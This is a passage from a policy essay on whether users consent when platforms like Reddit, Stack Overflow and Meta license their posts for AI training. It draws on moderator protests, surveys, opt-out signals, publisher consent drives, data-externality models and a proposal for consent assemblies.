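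Reddit could first ask users for a separate permission to negotiate with AI developers for them. Users should be able to join the forum without granting it, and to withdraw it for future deals without deleting their posts. This would make Reddit something like an agent for those who agreed, but it would leave out everyone who didn't answer.

The arrangement would also have to settle how the money is divided. Reddit could keep a published commission and give users the rest, or let them choose a common purpose for it, such as paying for moderation tools. Sending each person a few cents would waste effort. A commission based on the sale price would still tempt Reddit to sell permission for as many uses as possible, so a fixed fee to cover its costs would be safer.

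The conflict with shareholders is harder to remove, and good intentions among Reddit's managers wouldn't be enough. It would be more reliable to give the power to license posts for AI training to a separate body with legal duties to users. Its members could be elected or chosen by lot, as long as users could replace them and the body could reject a deal that Reddit wanted. Members would need to see the whole contract, and users would need to see at least the price, permitted uses and deletion rules. People without accounts should be able to ask the same body to exclude material about them, because account holders can't vote away other people's rights.

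Reddit would also benefit from getting a real mandate from its users. *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* suggests that companies are better placed to sue scrapers when they can document their authority. A mandate would be better evidence of that authority than a clause few users have read. However, Reddit would have to accept that users might tell it to stop selling their content.

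## What protests, moderator strikes and surveys show

Without a mandate from users, anyone asking whether they agree to AI training has to infer it from their actions and survey answers. A programmer who overwrites his Stack Overflow answers because of the OpenAI deal has clearly refused, even if the terms give him no power to refuse. It is much harder to infer the views of a programmer who does nothing. He may approve of the deal, not care about it, think protest is pointless, or never have heard of it. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University and helps moderate a history forum on Reddit, thinks ignorance and helplessness are both common. In ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit, Stack Overflow*, she said that most people "just have no idea" that companies use their data.

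The two largest moderator protests, the Reddit blackout and the Stack Exchange strike, took place in mid-2023, months before Reddit and Stack Overflow announced their deals with Google and OpenAI. The participants can't have been objecting to those deals, although commentators often cite both protests as revolts against AI training.

### The Reddit blackout

In April 2023, Reddit announced that it would charge outside developers for heavy use of its Data API. Huffman, the chief executive, mainly blamed AI companies, which had been training language models on Reddit's comments for free (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, *Reddit Rehab*, 2025). But the price of 24 cents per 1,000 requests also applied to developers of alternative Reddit apps. The developer of Apollo, an app with about 900,000 daily users, calculated that he would owe roughly $20 million a year.

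Many moderators used these apps because they had tools that Reddit's own app lacked, and some blind users also depended on them. The protesters asked for lower prices and continued access to moderation and accessibility tools. On 12 June, moderators began closing their forums, known as subreddits, to the public. Nearly 9,000 went offline, according to the New Statesman (2023). Organisers had planned a 48-hour protest, but many subreddits stayed closed for longer. Slashdot's *Thousands of Subreddits Remain Dark as Reddit Protests Approach Third Week* cites the Guardian's count of 2,503 still closed.

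Reddit exempted some accessibility apps and moderation tools but kept its prices. Huffman said he regretted that the prices had surprised developers. Reddit also threatened to remove moderators who kept their subreddits closed, and it replaced some moderators of large subreddits, according to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024). The moderators of Reddit's largest art forum reopened it but for a time accepted only pictures of the comedian John Oliver. Apollo and several other apps shut down at the end of June, and the protest faded without a settlement.

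The blackout is weak evidence of what moderators thought about AI training, because a moderator who wanted to save Apollo might have been happy for Google to pay for Reddit's comments or might have hated the idea. The protest is better evidence that moderators objected to Reddit making a major decision without them. In *From Volunteerism to Corporatization*, Schmitz and Samory (2025) similarly interpret it as a sign of growing tension over power between Reddit's owners, moderators and users.

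The number of closed subreddits also does not show how many users supported the protest. Some moderators polled their members before closing, but a moderator could shut out millions of readers without asking any of them, so moderators were also deciding on other people's behalf. Participation in a blackout depends on how well moderators know each other as well as on how angry they are. MIT Media Lab's *Going Dark* examines an earlier protest, in July 2015, when moderators closed 2,278 communities and persuaded Reddit to negotiate. It links participation to factors such as the moderators' work, their relations with each other and with the company, and how isolated their communities were.

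### The Stack Exchange strike

Stack Overflow is the largest site in Stack Exchange, a network of 173 question-and-answer sites that one company runs. Volunteers do most of the moderation, and each site's users elect a few moderators with extra powers. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people began pasting its answers into the sites to earn reputation points quickly. The answers often looked convincing but were wrong, so Stack Overflow temporarily banned them and moderators started removing them.

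At the end of May 2023, Stack Overflow told moderators to stop suspending people for AI-written posts in nearly all cases. IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) quotes a vice-president, Philippe Beaudette, who explained the change by saying that detection tools had an "alarmingly high rate of false positives" and that moderators had suspended newcomers who wrote their own answers. Moderators replied that they had never relied much on such tools. They were also angry that the company's private instructions to them were stricter than its published ones, and that it had forbidden them to share the details.

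The strike began on 5 June. Moderators and users stopped removing spam, reviewing posts and, in many cases, answering questions. Their open letter had more than 1,100 signatures within four days, including those of 127 of the network's 538 official moderators. Beaudette called this a "small number". One of the organisers told IT Brew that the strike included most of the busiest moderation teams, and that spam was now often staying up for half an hour or more.

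Strikers wanted the company to withdraw the policy, publish its private instructions and consult them before making major changes. They also wanted it to resume publishing the data dump, which researchers and offline libraries used as a free copy of everything on the network. They disagreed among themselves about AI itself. *June 5 strike*, a guide for strikers on the network's astronomy site, says it was "disputed" whether stopping the company's other AI projects was a goal.

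Each side chose three negotiators, who reached an agreement on 2 August. Moderators could again remove a post if it showed one strong sign of AI authorship or several weaker ones. The company promised to keep the data dump free and to give moderators at least seven working days to comment on any binding policy for the whole network. It also accepted a procedure for moderators to vote on whether it had broken its agreement with them. In polls of the strikers, moderators voted 50 to 0 to end the strike and the wider group voted 130 to 7. The organisers called off the strike on 7 August, after nine weeks.

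This was a much better result than Reddit's moderators got, but it gave users little say over data licensing. The agreement covered moderation, policies and changes to the sites. It did not give moderators a vote on contracts with AI developers, and nine months later the company announced its deal with OpenAI.

In *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) studied the causes of the strike using 2,070 messages from the network's policy forum and interviews with 14 users, moderators and former staff. They found that resentment had been building since at least 2019, when the company dismissed a well-known moderator without warning. One former moderator thought there would have been no strike if the same AI problem had arisen in 2015, when people still trusted the company.

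The interviews are more informative about licensing than the strikers' demands are. Many contributors accepted that the company would make money from their work, but they expected the knowledge to stay free for everyone and contributors to get credit. A former moderator complained that after 15 years of contributions, "now we are not even mentioned". They objected to particular conditions of use, and their expectations fit the Creative Commons licence well. A platform that offered proper credit and kept its archive open might satisfy them without asking each of them about training. But Wu and colleagues contacted 195 people to get their 14 interviews, and those who agreed probably cared more about the network than most of its users do.

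### The deletions of May 2024

The clearest protest against a data licensing deal was a small one on Stack Overflow. After the site announced its deal with OpenAI, some users tried to remove their answers. The site stops authors from deleting many answers that other people rely on, such as those the questioner has accepted, so several users edited theirs instead. ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* quotes one user who wrote, "I'm just going to delete/deface my answers one by one."

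A games designer called Ben replaced his highest-rated Stack Overflow answers with a message protesting the site's deal with OpenAI. Within an hour, moderators had restored the originals and suspended his account for seven days, according to TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal*. On a sister site for system administrators, a moderator wrote that staff had asked for 30-day suspensions without a warning because undoing the edits took so long. That moderator directed protesters to the company's legal and data protection form instead.

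Stack Overflow argued that the answers no longer concerned only the people who wrote them. ITPro describes an email telling one protester that posts become part of "the collective efforts of others who have also contributed", although it could not confirm that the email came from the company. The argument is a good one for the site itself. If a programmer wipes an answer from 2012, people lose a working solution, and the comments and corrections below it stop making sense. But deleting it would hardly hurt OpenAI, which could easily have an older copy.

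But Stack Overflow can keep an answer on the page, where readers need it, without supplying it to OpenAI. The company could have restored Ben's answers and excluded them from the feed it sells. Anyone could still have copied them under the Creative Commons licence, so this would have given him only limited protection, but readers would at least have kept the answers without the company selling them.

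Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told ABC News that the protesters numbered in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users. This comparison makes the protest look smaller than it was. The whole network gets a little over 100 million visitors a month, but most of them only read answers and have no posts to delete. A fairer comparison would be with the people who wrote the archive, with more weight given to those who wrote its most useful parts.

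Even then, the protesters would be a small minority, and the others may well have had no objection. But the remaining authors can't all be counted as supporters of the deal. Many had stopped visiting years before and probably missed the news. Those who did follow it could see moderators reversing the edits and temporarily suspending the people who made them, which gave them reason not to join in even if they objected. Because protesters were punished, their small number is weak evidence of how many authors agreed.

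### Who leaves

If protest is hard to interpret, leaving might seem a better test, because users give something up when they leave. Waltenberger and colleagues measured departures after Reddit's API charges took effect. They identified 9,125 people who had posted in forums about six alternative apps during 2023, then compared their activity in the four months before the June protests with their activity from August to November. The average number active each day fell by 22%, and their comments fell by 16%.

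Some of these people would have left anyway, and there was no similar group of unaffected users to compare them with. But the timing suggests that the shutdown caused much of the loss. In the sample, 331 people made their final comment on 30 June, the day before the shutdown, compared with about six a day over the previous six months.

Overall activity on Reddit barely changed. In ten large subreddits popular with the app users, the average number of people commenting each day was about 127,000 both before and after. Lemmy, a similar but much smaller service, grew from about 1,400 active users to 69,000 in a month, then lost more than half of them. The researchers conclude that most people found it easier to switch to Reddit's official app than to move to another site.

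They also checked whether people who publicly threatened to leave did so. The number of these users active on an average day fell from 75 to 41, a drop of 45%. That is a substantial decline, but much smaller than the threats alone would have predicted. The group is small, but data comparing what users say they will do with what they do is rare.

People often stay on a platform for reasons unrelated to approval. Some unhappy Stack Exchange contributors moved to Codidact, a non-profit alternative that volunteers had set up after the 2019 dispute. Wu and colleagues quote a contributor who liked Codidact but stayed on Stack Exchange because it was the only large site with carefully edited answers. Another, who had helped build an alternative, learned that "communities don't migrate. Communities fragment." Both sites need enough people to answer questions, so a user who leaves without the others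 gives up most of what made the old site useful.

*How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media Users Dynamics* (Liu, 2026), a master's thesis at Boston University, examines users' response to AI training, which did not prompt either of those departures. In October 2024, X announced terms that explicitly let it train generative AI on users' posts. Liu followed creators, developers and scholars who often posted about authorship or data use. The creators' posting rose sharply to around 140 posts a day in early November, then fell below its earlier level after the terms took effect. Creators also wrote roughly three-quarters of the posts about leaving X.

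This fits the idea that people whose income depends on their work object most strongly to AI training. But the American presidential election was on 5 November, at the height of the surge, and many people left X for the rival service Bluesky that month because of the politics of X's owner, Elon Musk. The two causes are hard to separate in the thesis. Its comparison group consists of sports accounts with just over 300 posts in three months, and Liu chose the main group because its members already cared about the subject.

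### Whether contributions fall after a deal

A licensing deal might also make people contribute less without leaving. This is difficult to measure at Stack Overflow because activity was already falling sharply when the company made its deals, now that programmers could ask ChatGPT instead. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with Russian and Chinese equivalents of the site, whose users had limited access to the chatbot. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Burtch and colleagues that found the decline was especially strong among new users, and one by Li and Kim that found large falls in the number and quality of answers, particularly from heavy users.

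All of this could have happened even if Stack Overflow had never licensed any posts. Comparing the number of answers before and after May 2024 would mix the deal's effect with that of chatbots, and perhaps with lasting bitterness from the strike.

Reddit's user figures are also inconclusive. Its daily users rose from 73 million in 2023 to 130 million in 2026, despite the blackout and the deals, which makes a mass revolt unlikely. But the total includes people who only read, so it could rise even if experienced contributors were writing less.

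A case from before ChatGPT gives cleaner evidence. In summer 2020, Unsplash, a website where photographers share pictures for free use, released a set of 25,000 images that companies could use to develop AI. Christian Peukert and colleagues, in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (2024), compared photographers whose pictures were in the set with those whose pictures were not. Photographers with pictures in the set left the site at a higher rate than usual and uploaded new pictures much more slowly. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs, and people with more pictures in the set reacted more strongly than people with fewer.

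The Unsplash photographers had already let anyone use their pictures for free, even commercially. Their reaction suggests that some people who accept a very broad licence still object when their own work is actually used for AI training. However, Unsplash chose the images, and the photographers it chose may have differed from the rest in ways that the comparison missed. They could also see that their work was in the set. A parent whose comment about infant sleep is one of billions in Reddit's archive doesn't find out in this way, and would probably react less even with the same opinion of AI training.

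### What people say when someone asks them

Surveys reach people who would never join a protest. In 2025, noyb commissioned a poll of 1,000 Facebook and Instagram users in Germany, and only 7% wanted Meta to use their personal data to train AI. Because noyb was campaigning against the training, it had an obvious interest in a low number. The wording helped produce one, since people who don't mind the training would not necessarily say they want it.

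The poll seriously weakens the argument that Meta can train on users' content without asking because they would have agreed anyway, though it doesn't show that 93% would refuse if asked. For that argument to work, a large majority of those who don't want the training would have to be willing to accept it, and Meta would need evidence that they are.

Surveys of creators find stronger opposition. For a University of Cambridge report on AI and the novel, Clementine Collett (2025) surveyed 258 published novelists and 74 people who work in publishing. About 86% preferred an opt-in rule for AI training. Novelists write for a living and compete directly with machine-written books, so these answers can't be generalized to someone who wrote a quick forum comment. They are more relevant to an illustrator who posts her portfolio on Instagram.

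The British government received more than 11,000 responses to its consultation on copyright and AI, which closed in February 2025. Of those who answered the online questionnaire, 88% wanted to require developers to get a licence in every case, while 3% supported the opt-out rule that the government preferred. But people chose whether to respond, and creative organisations urged their members to do so, which makes the result more like a petition than a poll. The smaller sample of 1,000 German users is probably a better guide to ordinary opinion.

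Unprompted posts have a similar bias. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to find and sort 575,000 Reddit posts about harms from AI. In the category for training on people's data without consent, users describe "horror" at learning that a company trains on their data, and complain that opt-out settings are hard to find or reset after updates. The researchers searched the 1,000 subreddits where complaints about AI were most common, so the posts are evidence of what bothers people but not of how many are bothered. They add that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

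Most of this team worked at Google, which pays Reddit for posts to train its models. Yet in their ethics statement, they accept that making a post public "does not equate to implicit user consent for research reuse". They paraphrased quotes from posts, published only summaries, and used a service that guaranteed not to train on the text. It is hard to see why a public post would imply consent to commercial training if it doesn't imply consent to a study of AI harms.

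The main weakness of all these surveys is that respondents give up nothing by answering. Someone can tell a pollster that they oppose AI training and still post holiday photos on Instagram the same evening. This could mean that people don't mean what they say, as companies sometimes conclude, but it could equally mean that they value Instagram more than they dislike the training. Users' choices would show which explanation is right if they could refuse training without giving up the service.

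A better survey would therefore describe a realistic choice. It could ask the parent whether Reddit may license the sleep comment to Google if Reddit keeps the money, and then ask again with credit, payment or a ban on certain uses. Answers would probably vary with the conditions, as the Stack Exchange interviews suggest. Even a perfect poll could only estimate how many users agree, so Meta would still not know which users belong to the 7%.

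## Asking each user

Meta could find out who belongs to the 7% by asking each user. When someone opens Instagram, the app could show them one question about AI training and store the answer with their account, as it does their notification settings. Reddit and Stack Overflow could do the same. The hard part is deciding what to do with the posts of people who don't answer.

Under an opt-in rule, posts by users who don't answer stay out of the training set. The main argument for this rule is that its mistakes are easier to correct. As *Training AI on User-Generated Content* notes, a developer can add a post to a later training set but generally can't remove it from a model it has already trained. Suppose a parent who wrote a comment about infant sleep never saw the question. If the parent would have said yes, an opt-in rule loses the developer one comment, and the developer can ask again next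 year. An opt-out rule would let a model learn from the comment even if the parent would have said no.

An opt-out rule gives developers much more text than an opt-in rule, and it doesn't bother the many people who don't care. It makes most sense to someone who thinks training on public posts needs no permission, since the opt-out is then a courtesy to people who feel strongly. If training does need permission, the platform has to treat people's silence as permission.

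A forced choice makes people say yes or no before they can keep using the site, so the platform gets an explicit answer from every active user. But someone who opened the app to reply to a friend may press whichever button closes the window, so the size and wording of the buttons can decide the result. Someone who closed their Reddit account in 2017 will never see the question, so the platform still needs a default for former members.

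The platform must also decide what a user's answer covers. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* recommends that AI assistants in encrypted messaging apps generally stay off until users switch them on. Private messages need stricter rules than forum posts because these apps are meant to keep messages confidential, but in both cases it matters how easily a person can change their answer later and what happens when several people share a conversation. A Stack Overflow answer often contains other users' corrections, which the programmer's consent doesn't cover.

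A platform could also pay each person under any of these designs. Another option is to address developers directly by publishing a signal that their crawlers can read. European copyright law relies heavily on such signals.

### The European reservation of rights

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including companies that train commercial models, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which means analysing large amounts of material automatically. The permission doesn't apply if the rightholder has "expressly reserved" the use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for online material. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. Rightholders who don't want developers to mine their work must therefore opt out.

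A Hungarian court has asked the EU's highest court whether Article 4 applies to training a language model. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal*, reports that the case was still pending in October 2026 and that national laws differ. In Germany, a reservation for online works counts only in machine-readable form. Poland requires metadata as well, while the Slovak law doesn't mention form. The comic artist Sarah Andersen wrote "no A.I." on her X profile, but *Training AI on User-Generated Content* doubts that such a sentence qualifies as machine-readable. Courts disagree about whether ordinary language is enough.

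Nearly all reservations are in robots.txt, where a site can disallow AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, by name. The site can also add a newer kind of line called a Content Signal, which can allow search engines to use the site but refuse AI training.

The parent owns the copyright in the sleep comment, so the right to reserve it is theirs, but Reddit writes the site's robots.txt. A court might treat Reddit's reservation as the parent's. In December 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg attributed an image agency's reservation to a photographer whose picture had ended up in a dataset for AI training, because the agency was acting as a licensee under a contract. The case then went to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which had not ruled by October 2026.

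A reservation also stops only developers who rely on Article 4. Google has a contract with Reddit, so it can rely on Reddit's sublicence instead. Reddit could therefore refuse every crawler on its users' behalf and then sell access to the same companies. That would protect the parent against developers who have no contract with Reddit, but it would also make Reddit's licence worth more.

Some collectors miss refusals or ignore them. *How Do Data Owners Say No* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned image links used to train image models. It estimates that about 122 million of the English items carry some sign of a copyright notice. Among items from the 50 most common web domains in the part studied, 60% came from sites whose terms forbid scraping. The researchers also checked 955 images by hand and found watermarks on 106. Detection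 programs often mistook other text for a watermark.

A watermark or copyright notice doesn't necessarily mean that the work's owner refuses AI training. But someone collecting training data who wanted to respect people's wishes would have to check the picture, its caption and metadata, and the site's terms and robots.txt. An illustrator who puts "no AI" across her drawings can't tell whether collectors will check for it.

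### Who set the signals on 3.4 million websites

The European rule assumes that each reservation reflects a decision by the rightholder. Lawenda checked this in October 2026 by collecting robots.txt files and other signals from 3,445,751 websites in Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. The share of sites that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in Czechia.

Lawenda then worked out who had written each signal. Many small businesses rent an online shop from a company that also writes the shop's robots.txt. Files from the same company follow a template, so Lawenda could separate them from files that owners might have written themselves. The number of sites that opted out depended heavily on the company's default.

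| Company and service | What an owner must do to opt out | Share of its sites that opt out |
|---|---|---:|
| IdoSell, online shops in Poland | Nothing | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, online shops in Czechia, Slovakia and Hungary | Nothing | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare, a network that speeds up and protects websites | Switch on its ready-made robots.txt | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace, a website builder | Switch on a setting | 0.19% |

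One company can therefore change a country's opt-out rate. Shoptet's template produced 78% of Czech opt-outs, and without it the rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Archived copies of 25 shops suggest that Shoptet added the line between early August and mid-September 2026. Within a few weeks, thousands of shopkeepers appeared to refuse AI training, though most of them had probably taken no action.

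Lawenda calls this delegated consent, a consent signal that a platform or other intermediary sets for its users. The term covers permissions as well as refusals, but the defaults in this study all refuse training, which makes them easier to justify than Reddit's licence. A shopkeeper who disagrees with Shoptet can change the setting, and crawlers can then collect the shop's text for future models, whereas a Reddit user can't undo training that has already happened. But if a default refusal also blocks AI assistants, a small shop may lose customers because of a setting its owner has never seen.

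A company that wants to respect its customers' choices could refuse AI training by default and tell them how to change the setting. It could also ask them when they sign up, as Cloudflare has done since July 2025 with a question about blocking AI crawlers, or set no preference until they choose one. Lawenda thinks refusing by default protects the most sites, while asking gives better evidence of an informed choice.

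The study is of limited use for judging Reddit or Meta because it covers people who run websites, not people who post on social media. A shopkeeper may want AI systems to find the shop's product descriptions, and has a settings page for the whole site. Someone who posts family photographs on Instagram has different worries and less control. Every default in the study also refuses training, so the study doesn't directly show how many people would keep a default that permits it. Research on defaults in other areas suggests that most would.

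Lawenda also didn't ask owners whether they knew about the settings. The hypotheses were formed after first looking at the data. The overall rates are probably too low, because the list of sites came from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of addresses from the Slovak registry, 4.30% of the working sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list.

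Even so, differences between shopkeepers are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 2% to 60%. If only 2% of Facebook's users acted on a choice about AI training, Meta couldn't conclude that the other 98% agreed under an opt-out system, and its critics couldn't conclude that they objected under an opt-in one.

### Publishers that asked and one that did not

Several publishers have sold text to AI developers, but only some asked each author first. HarperCollins sent requests to thousands of nonfiction authors, according to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*. An AI company would pay $5,000 per book, which the author and HarperCollins would split equally. Fortune (2024) reported that the author's $2,500 covered training for up to three years, and that authors could opt in or "pass on the opportunity". The terms limited the model to reproducing 200 consecutive words or 5% of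 a book's text.

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, welcomed the request but objected to how the money would be split. It argued that HarperCollins should keep little more than an agent's fee because its usual contract left AI rights with the authors, which would also mean that the publisher had to ask them.

Cambridge University Press decided to ask its authors for additional consent to AI licensing, although it thought it didn't have to. Ben Denne, who runs its academic books programme, explained in Authors Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) that a clause on derivative works in its old contracts "technically" covered such licensing, but the authors had signed without knowing that the technology was coming. The parent who accepted Reddit's broad licence before 2016 is in much the same position.

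Cambridge University Press treated silence as refusal and offered authors a 20% royalty on what it earned from AI licensing. By January 2025, it had contacted about 17,000 authors, and most had agreed. The press's *Generative AI* later put the number consulted at more than 40,000, again with a majority in favour, and reported that the press had then signed a "significant" deal. In The Bookseller's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment writes to 20k authors for AI licensing*, the managing director, Mandy Hill, called asking authors a "huge extra investment".

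Taylor & Francis, another academic publisher, sold Microsoft access to its authors' research in a deal worth about $10 million in the first year. Authors complained that nobody had told them, given them a chance to opt out or paid them extra, according to The Bookseller's *Academic authors shocked after Taylor & Francis sells access to their research*. The University of Edinburgh's library explains that the publisher didn't need their consent because it owned the copyright. This gives Taylor & Francis a stronger legal claim than Reddit, whose users keep their copyright, but its authors still complained.

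Cambridge's results weaken the argument that an opt-in rule would leave developers with too little to train on. But Cambridge offered its authors money and told them that attribution, which matters a great deal to academics, was a "red line" in its negotiations. Reddit's users have no such offer. Not everyone answers, either. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that MIT Press asked about 6,000 authors for their views on AI licensing and roughly 850 replied. Those who replied weren't opposed to generative AI as such, but a publisher still has to decide what to do about the other 5,000 or so.

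Books with several authors were harder. If every author had signed a contract, Cambridge required all of them to agree, and Denne said that a "sizable number" of books were held up because some authors had agreed and others hadn't. For collections with many contributors, Cambridge asked only the editors and treated their consent as covering everyone, because contacting each contributor would be "impossible". So even a publisher that took consent seriously relied on intermediary consent when there were many contributors. Cambridge's new contracts also make AI licensing opt-out, with a clause that applies unless the author asks to remove it.

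A long Reddit thread is more like such a collection than like a book by one author. But Reddit could ask people for consent when they log in, without sending them contracts to sign. If it then licensed only the comments of those who agreed, nobody else in the thread could block the deal. The licensed threads would be full of gaps, which might make them much less useful for teaching a model how people talk to each other.

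### Paying each person

HarperCollins could pay authors individually because each book earned thousands of dollars and the publisher already had a contract with its author. Anthropic's proposed settlement over pirated books offered about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works, according to Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit*. That was compensation afterwards, not a request for permission. By contrast, a thousand Reddit comments bring in less than two dollars a quarter, based on Reddit's figures.

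*Training AI on User-Generated Content* argues against paying users one by one. It contrasts this with an American law that put a levy on home recording equipment to compensate the music industry. That law moved money from a huge number of people who might copy music to a small number of rightsholders, whereas a few AI developers would have to pay millions of users. Someone would also have to decide whether only developers such as OpenAI owed money or also Nvidia, which makes the chips. Dividing the money would be difficult too, because a famous photographer's picture may be worth far more on the market than a stranger's snapshot but have no more influence on the model.

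These objections apply more strongly to a general levy on AI companies than to a platform sharing its licence fee. Reddit knows what Google pays, so nobody has to work out which companies to charge. Reddit could also split the fee by a rough rule, as Cambridge does when it divides a training payment among the licensed books. The tiny sums are a harder problem, and payment doesn't help people who object to the training itself. If Reddit sends them 17 cents but gives them no way to refuse, it has compensated them without getting their consent.

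### An opt-in rule through state consumer law

The same note proposes an opt-in rule for the United States, based on each state's laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. Legislatures can use these laws to ban specific practices. California, for instance, bans advertising furniture without making clear that the buyer must assemble it. The proposed rule would ban using or licensing user content to train generative AI without users' "specific informed consent". According to the note, courts probably wouldn't require this consent under existing law, since a platform that never promised not to license posts may not have deceived anyone.

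Users can sue under state consumer law themselves, which they can't do under the federal FTC Act. In Texas, companies also couldn't easily block these suits by putting a waiver in their terms, because a waiver requires the consumer to have a lawyer and roughly equal bargaining power, which people don't have when they join a social network. State attorneys general can enforce these laws too. Texas used its consumer law and its privacy laws to win a billion-dollar settlement from Meta over data about people's faces.

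According to the note, if a few large states passed the rule, many companies would probably follow it nationwide, as they often do with California's privacy law. Companies could instead apply it only where they must, or withdraw from those states, as some pornography sites have done in states that require them to check visitors' ages.

Ordinary users would probably gain less from the right to sue than professional creators would. Under the Texas law, people must show financial loss or serious mental anguish, and most posts, according to the note, have a market value of "exactly zero dollars". The parent would therefore depend on the attorney general, or on creators with enough at stake to sue. Even they might struggle to prove a claim against a developer that trained on a secret dataset held abroad.

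A developer might also argue that a state can't forbid copying that federal copyright law allows, which was part of the reasoning in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*. The state would have a better answer than X had, because its rule would return control to the copyright owners. But that answer may not be enough if courts decide that training is fair use.

Legislators would also have to define "specific informed consent" carefully. If a pop-up with a large "Agree" button is enough, millions of users could click it and be no better informed than the people who accepted NameDrop's terms.

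### Why informed people can still lose out

Even if every user understands the question and answers freely, they can still end up with a result that all of them dislike, because one person's data often reveals something about others.

Suppose a company offers to buy the medical records of two sisters, Ana and Bea, who have similar health. If both sell, each loses privacy that she values at 10. If only Bea sells, the company can guess enough about Ana from Bea's records that Ana loses privacy she values at 8. The same is true for Bea if only Ana sells.

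Ana expects Bea to sell. If Bea does, Ana loses 8 by refusing and 10 by selling. Selling adds only 2 to her loss, so she accepts a payment of 2. Bea reasons the same way. Together they receive 4 for a loss of 20, which leaves them 16 worse off than if neither had sold. Both sisters fully understood the deal, and each made a sensible choice given what she expected the other to do.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models this problem mathematically. In the version with two similar people, the correlation ρ measures how much one person's data reveals about the other. The equations imply that the payment covers a share of each person's loss equal to (2 − ρ²)²/4. The payment covers the whole loss if the two people's data are unrelated (ρ = 0), but only about 35% of it if ρ is 0.9. At that correlation, both people sell even if they value their privacy up to 2.8 times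 as highly as the company values the information.

Low prices for personal data are therefore poor evidence that people don't care about privacy. They may care a great deal but see little point in protecting information that others have already revealed. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem in this model, and can make it worse.

Whether the sale is wasteful depends on how much the sisters' records are worth to the company. If they were worth 30, the total gain would exceed the loss, although the company would get all of the gain. If they were worth only 6, the company would still buy them for 4, and the three of them together would be 14 worse off.

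The sisters might also both refuse. If selling alone would cost Ana 9, she won't accept a payment of 2 as long as she expects Bea to hold out. At that price, there are two stable outcomes, one where both sell and one where both refuse, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the company can bring about the one it prefers. If the sisters could make a binding agreement first, they would refuse anything below 20, which is an argument for letting people bargain together. The paper suggests another remedy, in which a trusted intermediary alters each person's data before the sale to remove what it reveals about others.

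The problem grows with the number of people. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) models a company that buys data from consumers and sells it to a shop, which uses it to set prices. The company pays each consumer only for what their own data adds. If everyone else's data already predicts 80% of the variation in what people will pay, and yours raises this to 80.1%, your payment depends on that extra 0.1 percentage points. With a very large number of similar consumers, the company can keep nearly all of the data's value.

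Removing names doesn't prevent this, because the shop can still learn what people like you are willing to pay. When consumers are similar, the company in the model even prefers anonymous data.

### How far this applies to public posts

Both models are about companies that profit by learning about the people whose data they buy. They fit the sleep comment poorly, because the parent has already published it and a developer mostly wants it to train an AI model on language and babies. Other parents' comments therefore do this parent little or no harm, and may help if the parent later asks a chatbot about a second child.

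Bergemann and colleagues allow for cases where one person's data benefits others. A driver's location, for example, can help other drivers avoid a traffic jam. In such cases, people may share too little because they consider only their own gain. A defender of opt-out could fairly cite this as a reason to include people who don't answer.

The privacy model fits some posts better. If one member of a family describes a hereditary illness on Facebook, relatives who refused all AI training still lose some control over what others can infer about them. The model could also apply to a small support group, where the stories most members share reveal a good deal about the few who stayed silent.

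The same reasoning may apply even more widely to competition, which neither paper models. An illustrator who posts on Instagram may worry that an image model will take her customers. If Meta can train on millions of other people's drawings, keeping hers out will make the model only slightly worse, and her customers may leave anyway. She therefore has little reason to turn down even a small payment. Every illustrator on Instagram could accept for the same reason, even though they would all prefer that nobody did.

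Her refusal still means that Meta may not use her drawings, and she has a justified complaint if it does. But she can't refuse on behalf of the other illustrators, who are entitled to say yes. Asking each of them can establish whose drawings Meta may use, but it doesn't let them decide together whether they want the model at all.

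## Letting users decide together

If a group of the illustrators on Instagram had the authority to answer for everyone, the illustrators could decide together. Kyi and colleagues propose a procedure called a consent assembly, in which a randomly selected group studies a planned use of people's data and then accepts it, rejects it or sets conditions.

A regulator or a company would start the process with a written request describing the planned use and its likely effects. The rest follows the citizens' assemblies that governments already use for difficult political questions. Organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. From the volunteers they draw 30 to 200 members by lot, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age and gender. Members first question the company, its critics and independent experts, then deliberate with a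 neutral facilitator. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support.

In their example, a start-up offers several platforms money for users' uploaded pictures to train a generative AI model. The users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties", but the platforms doubt that this covers AI training and can't trace everyone to ask again. A data protection authority therefore convenes an assembly. Its members include people who never uploaded a picture, because they may appear in someone else's. The authority also holds a separate assembly of women and racialised people, because of how AI systems have affected them. The assembly refuses because people who uploaded pictures before generative AI existed couldn't have foreseen this use. The start-up may still ask a new assembly about more recent pictures.

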